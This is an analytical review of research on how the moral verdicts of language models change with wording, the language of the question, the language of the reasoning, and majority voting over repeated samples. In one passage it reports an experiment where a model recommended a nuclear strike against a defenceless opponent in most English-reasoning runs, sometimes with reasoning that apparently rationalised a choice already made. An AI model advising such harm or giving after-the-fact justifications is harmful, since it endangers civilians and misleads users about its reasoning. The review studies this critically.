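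Calculation could help with moral questions in which the numbers differ and little else matters. If one vaccine plan would save 300 people for certain and another had a one-third chance of saving 600, a model that counted expected lives should choose the first plan whether the outcomes were described as gains or losses. In most dilemmas, other considerations matter too. In the footbridge dilemma, o3-mini's answers changed with the wording even though the count was always five against one, because the dispute is over whether the count should decide.

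Everyday conflicts usually contain no probabilities, and a model has to draw the relevant facts from a story. Even with gambles, reasoning helped less reliably when the odds were not stated. When given lists of past payoffs instead of odds, most of the open reasoning models moved well away from maximizing expected payoff, although GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1 changed little.

Restating the problem might carry over better than calculating. Before choosing, a model could write that Program A leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead, which is the same sentence under both wordings. It is doubtful that this would be enough, since GPT-4o-mini's cards showed both descriptions and its choices still followed the original one. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, asking the model to look past the user's wording helped less than half as much as replacing it. Replacing the wording is easy with a percentage,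 which has an exact complement, but for a quarrel between roommates, someone would first have to decide which version of the story is neutral.

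## The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

A neutral version of a story is even harder to find when the versions are in different languages. A model can infer something about the person asking from the language of a question, but not from the order of the options. A model that blames the narrator in English and clears them in Chinese may therefore not be failing a test of invariance, even though a good translation states the same facts.

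Suppose someone asks in Korean whether it was wrong to miss a grandparent's memorial rite. The language suggests that the relatives may have expected them to come, so a harsher verdict than for the same question in English might be reasonable. A difference in verdict between the two languages would be harder to defend if the person added that the family didn't care about the rite, or if the question were about a self-driving car and two groups of pedestrians.

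*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) gives some support to this distinction. It compares models' ratings of the same short stories in nine languages. The ratings differed more between languages when a story left unclear how an institution would act than when it stated that the institution had failed. In the second case, the differences were no larger than for personal dilemmas that involve no institution. The models may have used the language to fill in missing facts. But the uncertain stories may also be closer calls, where any feature of the prompt has more influence.

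Even if a model may treat the language of a question as evidence of the user's culture, it has to draw the right conclusion from it. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in six languages and found that their verdicts varied by language but did not consistently shift toward the values of that language's speakers. Language is also a rough guide to culture, since English and Spanish speakers live in dozens of countries.

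Some researchers prefer to adapt stories rather than translate them. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, object that a literal translation of a story set at Thanksgiving brings American customs into a Korean or Hindi test. Their Korean version replaces Amazon with a company such as Naver or Kakao. Adaptation suits a test of cultural knowledge, but a different verdict on an adapted story is not a failure of invariance, because the story has changed.

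### Language effects in direct answers

The language of the question affected models' verdicts before reasoning models existed. Jin and colleagues used Google Translate to put 460 trolley problems into every language they tested. They then compared each model's preferences in each language, such as how often it spared the young over the old, with those of Moral Machine participants.

Few of the 19 models matched people's preferences well, and the match varied considerably between languages. It was not clearly worse in languages with few speakers or little training text. The models answered without reasoning first, so language can change a verdict even without reasoning. Reasoning could weaken that influence or add to it.

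### Four combinations of story and reasoning

In one Reddit story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the ultimatum in English and supported the parents in Chinese. The verdict might have changed because the model read the story in Chinese or because it reasoned about it in Chinese.

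*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) also tested English stories with Chinese reasoning and Chinese stories with English reasoning, to separate the effects of the two languages. In the paternity example, the verdict depended only on the reasoning language.

The study used 847 stories from r/AmItheAsshole and 1,048 from a Chinese collection of moral questions, which were rewritten as first-person posts. Models translated each set into the other language. Nine reasoning models then judged whether the narrator of each story had acted wrongly, in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. A sentence in the system message set the reasoning language, and the rest of the instructions stayed the same.

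Let Y(s, r) be the percentage of narrators a model blames when the story is in language s and the reasoning in language r, with E for English and C for Chinese. The two effects are

story effect = ½ (|Y(C, E) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(E, C)|)

reasoning effect = ½ (|Y(E, C) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(C, E)|).

Each formula changes one language, holds the other fixed, and averages the size of the two resulting changes. These are the published figures for DeepSeek R1 on the Reddit stories:

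| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 43.4% | 30.3% |
| Chinese story | 37.5% | 31.3% |

Changing the story's language moves the rate by 5.9 points in the left column and 1.0 in the right, for an average story effect of 3.45 points. Changing the reasoning language moves it by 13.1 points in the top row and 6.2 in the bottom, for an average reasoning effect of 9.65 points.

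Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.2 points and an average story effect of 3.5 points across the nine models on the Reddit stories. On the Chinese-origin stories, the averages were 6.9 and 3.3 points. Reasoning in Chinese usually made the models more lenient.

The language a model reasons in can change its verdict. DeepSeek cleared many more narrators when it reasoned in Chinese, even though it read the same English stories. Restating a slanted question in neutral terms may not remove this effect, because the restatement is still in a particular language.

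The effects varied widely between models. Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, had a reasoning effect of more than 20 points, while both of Claude Sonnet 4's effects were below three. Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit part with eight of the models and Google's translations, and again found an average reasoning effect about twice the story effect (7.8 and 3.4 points). But in five of the eight, including Claude and Qwen, the two effects were within about a point of each other. Nearly all of the difference between the averages came from the other three models, Ernie, DeepSeek and Nemotron.

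### Shifts in the average and flips in single verdicts

These effects measure how far a model's overall rate of blame moves, which can hide flips in opposite directions. Flips matter more for invariance, and changing the reasoning language does not clearly cause more of them than changing the story's language. Averaging the published figures for the nine models gives flip rates on the Reddit stories of 18.3% when only the story's language changes and 17.8% when only the reasoning language changes. On the Chinese-origin stories, the rates are 16.1% and 13.1%.

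Flips caused by the reasoning language went more often in one direction, while flips caused by the story's language mostly cancelled out. In 13,017 pairs of answers that differed only in reasoning language, 2,518 verdicts flipped. Of these, 1,710 blamed the narrator with English reasoning and cleared them with Chinese reasoning, and the other 808 did the opposite. The difference of 902 is 6.9% of the pairs, which accounts for an overall shift of about seven percentage points towards clearing the narrator with Chinese reasoning.

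Li and colleagues ran each condition once, at temperature 0, and did not report how often verdicts flip between identical runs, so some of the flips that cancel out may be noise rather than an effect of language. Noise is a poor explanation for why more verdicts flipped toward leniency than toward severity.

Translation is another source of story flips. The translating model had instructions to adapt details where appropriate, so YouTube became the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and a text message became a WeChat message. In another post, a sister-in-law who "lives at home" with her mother became one who "lies flat" there, slang for giving up on ambition, which invites a harsher verdict. These changes cannot explain the reasoning effect, because that comparison uses the same story text both times.

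The published figures are not fully consistent. The rates listed for individual models on the Reddit stories give average effects of 11.3 and 7.2 points, not the reported 7.2 and 3.5. For xAI's Grok 4, they imply that the reasoning language shifted the rate by 19 points, but only 12% of its verdicts flipped, and a rate can't move by more than the share of verdicts that change. In the repetition with Google's translations, both of Grok's effects were below three points. DeepSeek's were 10.4 and 2.8, close to those worked out above. The direction of the main result looks sound, but "twice as large" is a rough estimate.

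### The instruction and the reasoning

To make a model reason in Chinese, Li and colleagues told it that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". This prompt assigns an identity as well as a language, so the model might judge as it expects a Chinese person to. It would then give a different verdict even if it reasoned in English.

Some models did not always follow the instruction, which gives an accidental test of this possibility. When told to, nearly all the models reasoned in Chinese about English stories, but DeepSeek and Grok reasoned in English about Chinese stories only about three quarters of the time. Among the six models that complied more than 90% of the time, the reasoning effect was 1.6 times the story effect on the Chinese-origin set and 1.5 times over both sets. Among the other three, which complied less often, it was 3.4 times.

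Ernie is the clearest case. When the Chinese-origin stories were in Chinese, it always reasoned in Chinese, whatever its instructions. Yet it blamed 43.6% of narrators when told to be a native English speaker and 31.5% when told to be a native Chinese speaker. The language of its reasoning therefore can't explain the 12-point gap, which most likely comes from the instruction.

Li and colleagues tried to separate identity from language by telling three models to answer in Chinese while applying the moral standards they would use in English. Compared with a plain English prompt, the original Chinese instruction had flipped 50.0% of Ernie's verdicts, 28.6% of Qwen's and 11.5% of Claude's. The new instruction reduced these rates to 36.7%, 25.0% and 7.7%. They took Qwen's small drop as a sign that language itself has an effect. But the test used only 30 stories, so the drop amounts to four verdicts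 for Ernie and apparently one each for Qwen and Claude.

The content of the reasoning seems to matter somewhat. Changing the reasoning language flipped 19.3% of verdicts overall but 14.5% in the quarter of pairs whose reasoning was most alike in meaning. The rate fell to 2.9% when the explanations were also very similar, but this is weak evidence about the reasoning, because the models gave their explanations after their verdicts, and explanations of opposite verdicts are bound to differ.

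Some of the language effect could also come from how much the models reasoned. The Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as the English. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, but the models may also have considered less, and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning.

### A nuclear launch in English and Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used the same four-way design with Japanese and found a much larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a fictional country in the last round of a strategy game. The country was already winning, and a nuclear launch would destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. The table shows the share of 30 runs in which the model launched.

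| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

By the formulas above, the reasoning effect is 64.5 points and the prompt effect is 21.5. The instruction here only told the model to "think, reason, and write" its internal analysis in the given language, without assigning it an identity.

Even so, the instruction itself had a large effect. With an English prompt and no instruction about language, the model launched in 40% of runs. Telling it to reason in English, which it would presumably have done anyway, raised that to 93%. This 53-point rise is almost as large as the effect of switching from English to Japanese reasoning. Touchent suggests that forcing deliberate analysis in English strengthens a habit of strategic calculation.

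The visible reasoning also probably did not come before the decision. The reply had to contain a message to the opponent, then the chosen action, then the reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 could have reasoned privately first, but Touchent ran it at low effort, a setting at which Huang found that it almost never did so. In many runs, then, the model may have chosen its action before writing any analysis. In English replies to the plain prompt, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs that used moral words such as "civilians" and in 11 of the 17 that did not. The model may have used those words to justify a choice it had already made.

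Touchent links the Japanese result to the place of nuclear trauma in Japanese culture and vocabulary. That may be part of the explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese (13%, against 53% in English). But without any instruction about reasoning, Sonnet never launched in French either, while Gemini always did. Five other models launched in most runs in every language, which left little room for a difference. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so slight changes of tone could explain part of the differences between languages, but not the drop from 93% to 37%, because both figures come from the same English prompt.

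### The missing condition without reasoning

Neither experiment included a condition without reasoning. Li and colleagues note that their design lacks a "decision-only baseline". Their results show that verdicts depend on which language a model is told to reason in, but not whether reasoning makes a model more or less sensitive to language.

Li and colleagues' findings don't show whether reasoning makes a model's verdicts more or less consistent across languages. Suppose translation flips 20% of verdicts when the model reasons in the user's language. Reasoning would have made the model more consistent if translation flips 25% of its direct answers, but less consistent if it flips only 10%. Even in the first case, changing the reasoning language alone could still flip many verdicts. A test should put the same stories to one model in two languages, with thinking on and off and no instruction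 about nationality, and repeat some prompts unchanged to measure the noise.

### Reasoning in one language for everyone

If the reasoning language changes verdicts, a company could have its model reason in one language regardless of which language the user writes in. This would make DeepSeek's overall rate of blame more consistent across languages. The rate differed by 12.1 points between the English and Chinese versions of the Reddit stories when DeepSeek reasoned in the story's language, by 5.9 points when it was told to reason always in English, and by 1.0 point when it was told to reason always in Chinese.

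Using a single reasoning language would improve the consistency of individual verdicts much less. Across the nine models, an average of 21.0% of verdicts on the Reddit stories flipped when the story and the reasoning both changed language, and 18.3% still flipped when only the story did. On the Chinese-origin stories, the figures were 18.2% and 16.1%. Noise and loose translation inflate all four figures, so a single reasoning language might remove a larger share of the true language effect than they suggest, but on this evidence it would not come close to making verdicts consistent across languages.

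Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B hardly ever reasoned in the user's language unless forced to, except when that language was Chinese. Li and colleagues used a simple instruction to tell Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini to reason in Chinese, but neither model did.

Reasoning in a single language might also impose one community's norms on everyone. In a story from the Chinese collection, the administrator of a discussion platform deletes every thread about a controversial public figure. The verdict reached entirely in English was that this was censorship and the administrator was to blame, while the verdict reached entirely in Chinese was that it was acceptable, because managing social media in China emphasizes "maintaining a clean cyberspace". Reasoning in English for all users could apply the English verdict's standard to Chinese administrators. In another case, a model answering in Chinese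 applied Chinese norms to a Reddit couple who showered together while staying with relatives. It sided with the hosts who objected and cited awkwardness in "Chinese family culture", though the couple had given no sign of being Chinese.

But reasoning in Chinese does not reliably bring a model closer to Chinese judgments. The annotations of the Chinese collection imply that the narrator was wrong in 50% of the stories. All the models blamed the narrator less often, and reasoning in Chinese lowered the rate further. This comparison is crude, since two judges can blame the same number of people and disagree about which ones. Li and colleagues also found that the moral concerns that best predicted a model's verdicts, such as harm or loyalty, kept nearly the same order of importance in all four combinations. The largest change was in how readily the model blamed anyone, which looks more like a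 general shift in strictness than the adoption of another culture's values.

The experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that a different remedy is to specify whose values should count. Each of their stories describes a character's values, and the model has to give the verdict from that character's point of view, so each question has a correct answer in every language. Forcing Qwen3-4B to reason in the user's language lowered its accuracy score by about two points out of 100. After further training on such stories, the model reasoned mostly in the user's language and scored about two points higher than the original model had when its reasoning language wasn't forced. Users could then read the reasoning behind its advice. Someone asking about a quarrel at home would have to supply the context that the stories provide, by saying where they live and what their family expects.

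## Repeated sampling and majority voting

Because a model samples its words at random, it may give different verdicts when asked the same question twice. Asking several times and taking the most common answer reduces this random variation, but it doesn't correct for the effects of wording or option order, because those are systematic.

### The same prompt asked again

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave each unedited Reddit story to four models three times each. All three verdicts matched for 96.1% of stories with GPT-4.1, 93.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 90.2% with Qwen2.5-72B and 86.6% with DeepSeek V3.

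For a random 200 stories they collected 15 answers instead of three and calculated how spread out the verdicts were, using normalized entropy:

NE = −(1/log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ

K is the number of possible verdicts, here five, and pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they divide evenly among the five verdicts. With 15 answers, a 14–1 split gives 0.15 and an 8–7 split gives 0.43. The average was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude, 0.093 for Qwen and 0.157 for DeepSeek.

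Verdicts flipped more often after rewriting for stories with higher entropy. To keep the two measures separate, van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71. According to their fitted curves, a rewrite flips 15–25% of verdicts at an entropy of 0.05 and 35–55% at 0.4.

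Rerunning the same prompt could alone produce most of that increase. If a model's answers are split between two verdicts, an entropy of 0.4 means a split of about 66 to 34, and two runs of the identical prompt would disagree 45% of the time. At an entropy of 0.05, they would disagree about 3% of the time. High entropy is therefore a good warning that the next answer may differ, but it doesn't show that wording has more influence on the verdicts for those stories.

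Flip rates are a poor measure of how wording affects a model's verdicts, because they hardly change when the verdicts are close to evenly split. If a rewrite lowered the chance of a verdict from 66% to 46%, answers to the two wordings would differ 51% of the time, but two answers to the original wording would already differ 45% of the time. Comparing how often each wording produces the verdict would show the 20-point drop.

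Low entropy does not guarantee robustness either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking nearly always answered "no" to Huang's yes-or-no questions, so repeating only one of them would usually show near-perfect consistency.

In the kidney experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, models rated the patient's responsibility in ten separate sessions per condition, at a temperature of 1. The median model gave its most common rating 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the question. Consistency was highest when models rated whether the patient was responsible for the harmful behavior on a five-point scale, and lowest for a similar question on a seven-point scale. These figures understate how stable the verdicts were, because a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a different answer.

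Comparing the ten sessions also could not reveal any effect of their shared format, in which the model could see its answers to earlier questions and scenarios. When the researchers asked each question on its own, the model chose to pick a patient at random 64% of the time, down from 83%.

### Whether reasoning makes repeated answers steadier

No published study seems to compare this variation on moral questions in the same model with reasoning on and off. Hosseini and colleagues charted each model's consistency in each mode but did not analyze the difference between modes. Madur reported a single range of instability for both modes combined, but has released the individual responses, so others could make the comparison.

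Two comparisons between different models provide no evidence that reasoning models are steadier. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports how often all 100 runs of a dilemma produced the same choice. The rate was 63.9% for GPT-4o, 60.4% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, 52.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 32.6% for Mistral Large. The gap between GPT-4o and R1 is only five cases out of 144. The test is also very strict, since a model with a 99% chance of making its usual choice on each run would have a 63% chance of deviating at least once in 100 runs.

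In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), the reasoning model o3's outputs varied more across six repeats than those of GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The experiment limited each output to 100 tokens, so it is unclear how much o3 could reason.

Huang's fitted values suggest the opposite for Claude Haiku 4.5, which became more decisive with thinking. On a dilemma where the model leans moderately one way (θ = 0.3), and ignoring any effect of wording, the formula implies that two identical prompts would get different answers 43% of the time without thinking and 19% with it. These percentages are inferred from a formula with limited support, but they compare the same model in both modes.

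### A method from arithmetic

Self-consistency voting began as a way to improve answers to problems with a known solution. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each problem and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single chain that used the most likely token at each step, and 74.4% with voting.

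The method relies on correct chains agreeing more often than incorrect ones. There may be several ways to work out that someone earns $18 from selling eggs, while mistakes can lead to many different numbers. If 40% of chains reach the right answer and the other 60% divide evenly among six wrong ones, the right answer wins with 40% of the vote to 10% for each wrong answer, even though most of the chains are wrong.

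This advantage disappears when there are only two possible answers. Every mistake then leads to the same wrong answer, so the right one wins only if more than half of the chains reach it. Voting still helped PaLM on StrategyQA, a set of factual yes-or-no questions, but by 6.3 points instead of 17.9.

*Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) shows that as the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most likely answer. Voting therefore removes the noise of individual samples but doesn't change which answer is most likely. If that answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

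Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting makes a right answer less likely. Two small models answered 198 graduate-level science questions, at least 64 times each. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on fewer questions outweighed the losses. A stronger model would presumably have fewer such losses, since its most likely answer would more often be right.

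### What a majority means without an answer key

Nobody can check whether majority voting on a moral dilemma has strengthened a good verdict or a bad one. The majority shows only which verdict the model gives most often to that particular prompt, which is useful to know but depends on the prompt as well as the model.

The reasoning chains behind a majority may also give different reasons. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models judge moral scenarios in four steps and used another model to score how much each step drew on five ethical theories. Only 16.4% to 17.8% of the chains had the same dominant theory in all four steps. Some of the switching may mean little, because the third step's instructions asked for multiple perspectives and even the leading theory at each step averaged less than 30 points out of 100.

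In arithmetic, getting the same answer by different methods is evidence that the answer is right. Arguments from different moral theories might support a verdict in a similar way if they were independent. But five reasoning chains from one model start from the same prompt, so wording that biases one of them toward a verdict will probably bias the others the same way.

### How voting can enlarge an order effect

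Suppose a model picks option X 70% of the time when X comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. If p is the chance that one answer picks X, the chance that at least three of five answers do is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

This gives 84% for the first order and 32% for the second. Voting has increased the order effect from 30 points to 52.

The result differs if the model favors X in both orders. The table compares the 70% and 40% example with a model that picks X 90% of the time in one order and 70% in the other. The flip rate is the chance that the two orders produce different verdicts.

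| | One answer | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite leanings: X chosen in each order | 70% / 40% | 84% / 32% | 98% / 15% |
| Opposite leanings: flip rate | 54% | 62% | 83% |
| Same leaning: X chosen in each order | 90% / 70% | 99% / 84% | 100% / 98% |
| Same leaning: flip rate | 34% | 17% | 2% |

Voting makes verdicts more stable when the same option is the most common answer under both presentations. When the presentation changes which option is most common, single samples reverse only some of the time, but the majority verdict almost always reverses. For a model that answers without reasoning, setting the temperature to 0 has the same effect as an unlimited vote, since it always selects the most likely answer. With reasoning, temperature 0 produces only one chain of reasoning, which may not end in the most common verdict.

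Majority voting can shrink or widen the gap between two versions of a prompt, and Himmelreich's trolley results include an example of each. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to pulling the lever 100% of the time with the answer options in one order and 88% in the other. If its answers were independent draws at those rates, a vote of five would raise the 88% to 99% and nearly remove the order effect. GPT-4o answered "yes" 38% of the time when the prompt only named the dilemma and asked "Should you pull the lever?", and 100% of the time when the prompt described it. Under the same assumption, a vote of five would lower the 38% to about 28%, widening the gap from 62 points to 72.

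The treatment of refusals can also determine whether a majority vote shows an order effect. On the footbridge question, o3 most often gave no clear answer with the answer words in the original order, and most often said "no" with them reversed. If refusals count as votes, the result of a large enough vote would change from "no clear answer" to "no" when the order is reversed. If the researcher discards them, as Bahuguna did with replies that contained no answer, both orders give "no" and o3 appears unaffected by order.

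### Pooling votes across presentations

Collecting votes in both orders can cancel an order effect. In the example with opposite leanings, the model picks X in 55% of answers when each order is used half the time. A system that chose the order at random for each of five samples and took the majority vote would pick X 59% of the time, regardless of the order in which the user listed the options.

The verdict would still be close to a coin toss, and two users asking the same question would get different verdicts 48% of the time. With 25 votes, the system would pick X 69% of the time, and it would need about 100 votes to reach the 84% that five votes gave in one order. Pooling makes the verdict independent of the order, but the model still lacks a clear preference.

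Pooling also balances only the features that someone has thought to vary. A study can test both orders of two options, but it can't test every wording of a dilemma. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, defined a model's preference as the total probability of an action over all rephrasings of a scenario. They approximated this by sampling rephrasings and randomizing the order of the options. Each of their 1,079 dilemmas had six possible actions, which represented different moral values.

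Their results still depended on how many actions they offered at once. GPT-4o rarely chose the action that represented sanctity when it had several options, but accepted it comparatively often when it was the only one offered. The two results are consistent, because an action can be acceptable without being the best of six, but they show that an average over rephrasings applies only to the kind of question that was asked.

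When samples are limited, varying the form of a question is usually better than repeating one form. Repetition accounted for only about 10% of the variance on Huang's rating scales. If the same share applied to single answers, asking ten times in one form would reduce the total variance by 9%, while asking once in each of ten forms would reduce it by 90%. Varying the form also saves computation, which matters when answers include long reasoning. For Qwen3.5 in Madur's experiment, a vote of five would need about 13,000 reasoning tokens.

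### Evidence from models that judge summaries

No published experiment seems to have tested whether voting makes moral verdicts less sensitive to framing, wording or option order, with or without reasoning. Madur's comparison of modes and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's baseline both used the most common of three answers, but neither paper reports how much the vote changed sensitivity to wording.

The closest evidence comes from a task with human labels. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three models whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles. Each model judged every summary three times. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

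| Model | One run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting raised all three models' scores by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off harms accuracy, but the drops are no larger than about one standard deviation of single-run scores. It is safer to conclude that turning sampling off makes the output repeatable but not more accurate.

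The DeepSeek and Qwen models, which can both reason before answering, also gave more consistent answers than Llama. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, DeepSeek scored 0.63, Qwen 0.79 and Llama 0.33. Reasoning may not explain the gap, because the models differ in other ways and chain-of-thought prompting did not improve consistency. In a harder task, choosing the better of two conversations, Qwen3 gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

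These results support voting as a way to reduce random error when a right answer exists and the model finds it more often than not. They don't show that the majority answer would stay the same if the prompt were reworded, because the researchers repeated the same prompts.

### Showing the split instead of one verdict

A chatbot could report how its answers split instead of presenting the majority as its verdict. A user who sees that six of ten answers favored telling a friend the truth can tell that the model's answers were almost evenly divided, which the verdict alone would not show. Small samples can mislead, though, because five answers from a model with no preference between two verdicts would split 4–1 or 5–0 about 38% of the time.

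Users might also mistake a lopsided split for a high chance of being right. In Bahuguna's experiment, Qwen's most common answer was correct only 52.5% of the time even when its answers agreed most. Llama's was correct 28.6% of the time when its answers agreed most, which was less often than when they agreed least. The split also depends on the temperature, and reasoning may make it more lopsided by making the model more decisive, whether or not the model's judgment improves.

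Splits are more informative when reported separately for each presentation. If a model picks X in 11 of 20 answers, it may be undecided, or it may favor whichever option comes first. Seven picks of X out of ten in one order and four out of ten in the other would suggest an order effect, while six and five would suggest a close call. Ten answers per order are too few to reliably distinguish an order effect from a close call, since a gap of three or more would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. With 100 answers per order, 70 and 40 picks of X would be clear evidence that the order matters.
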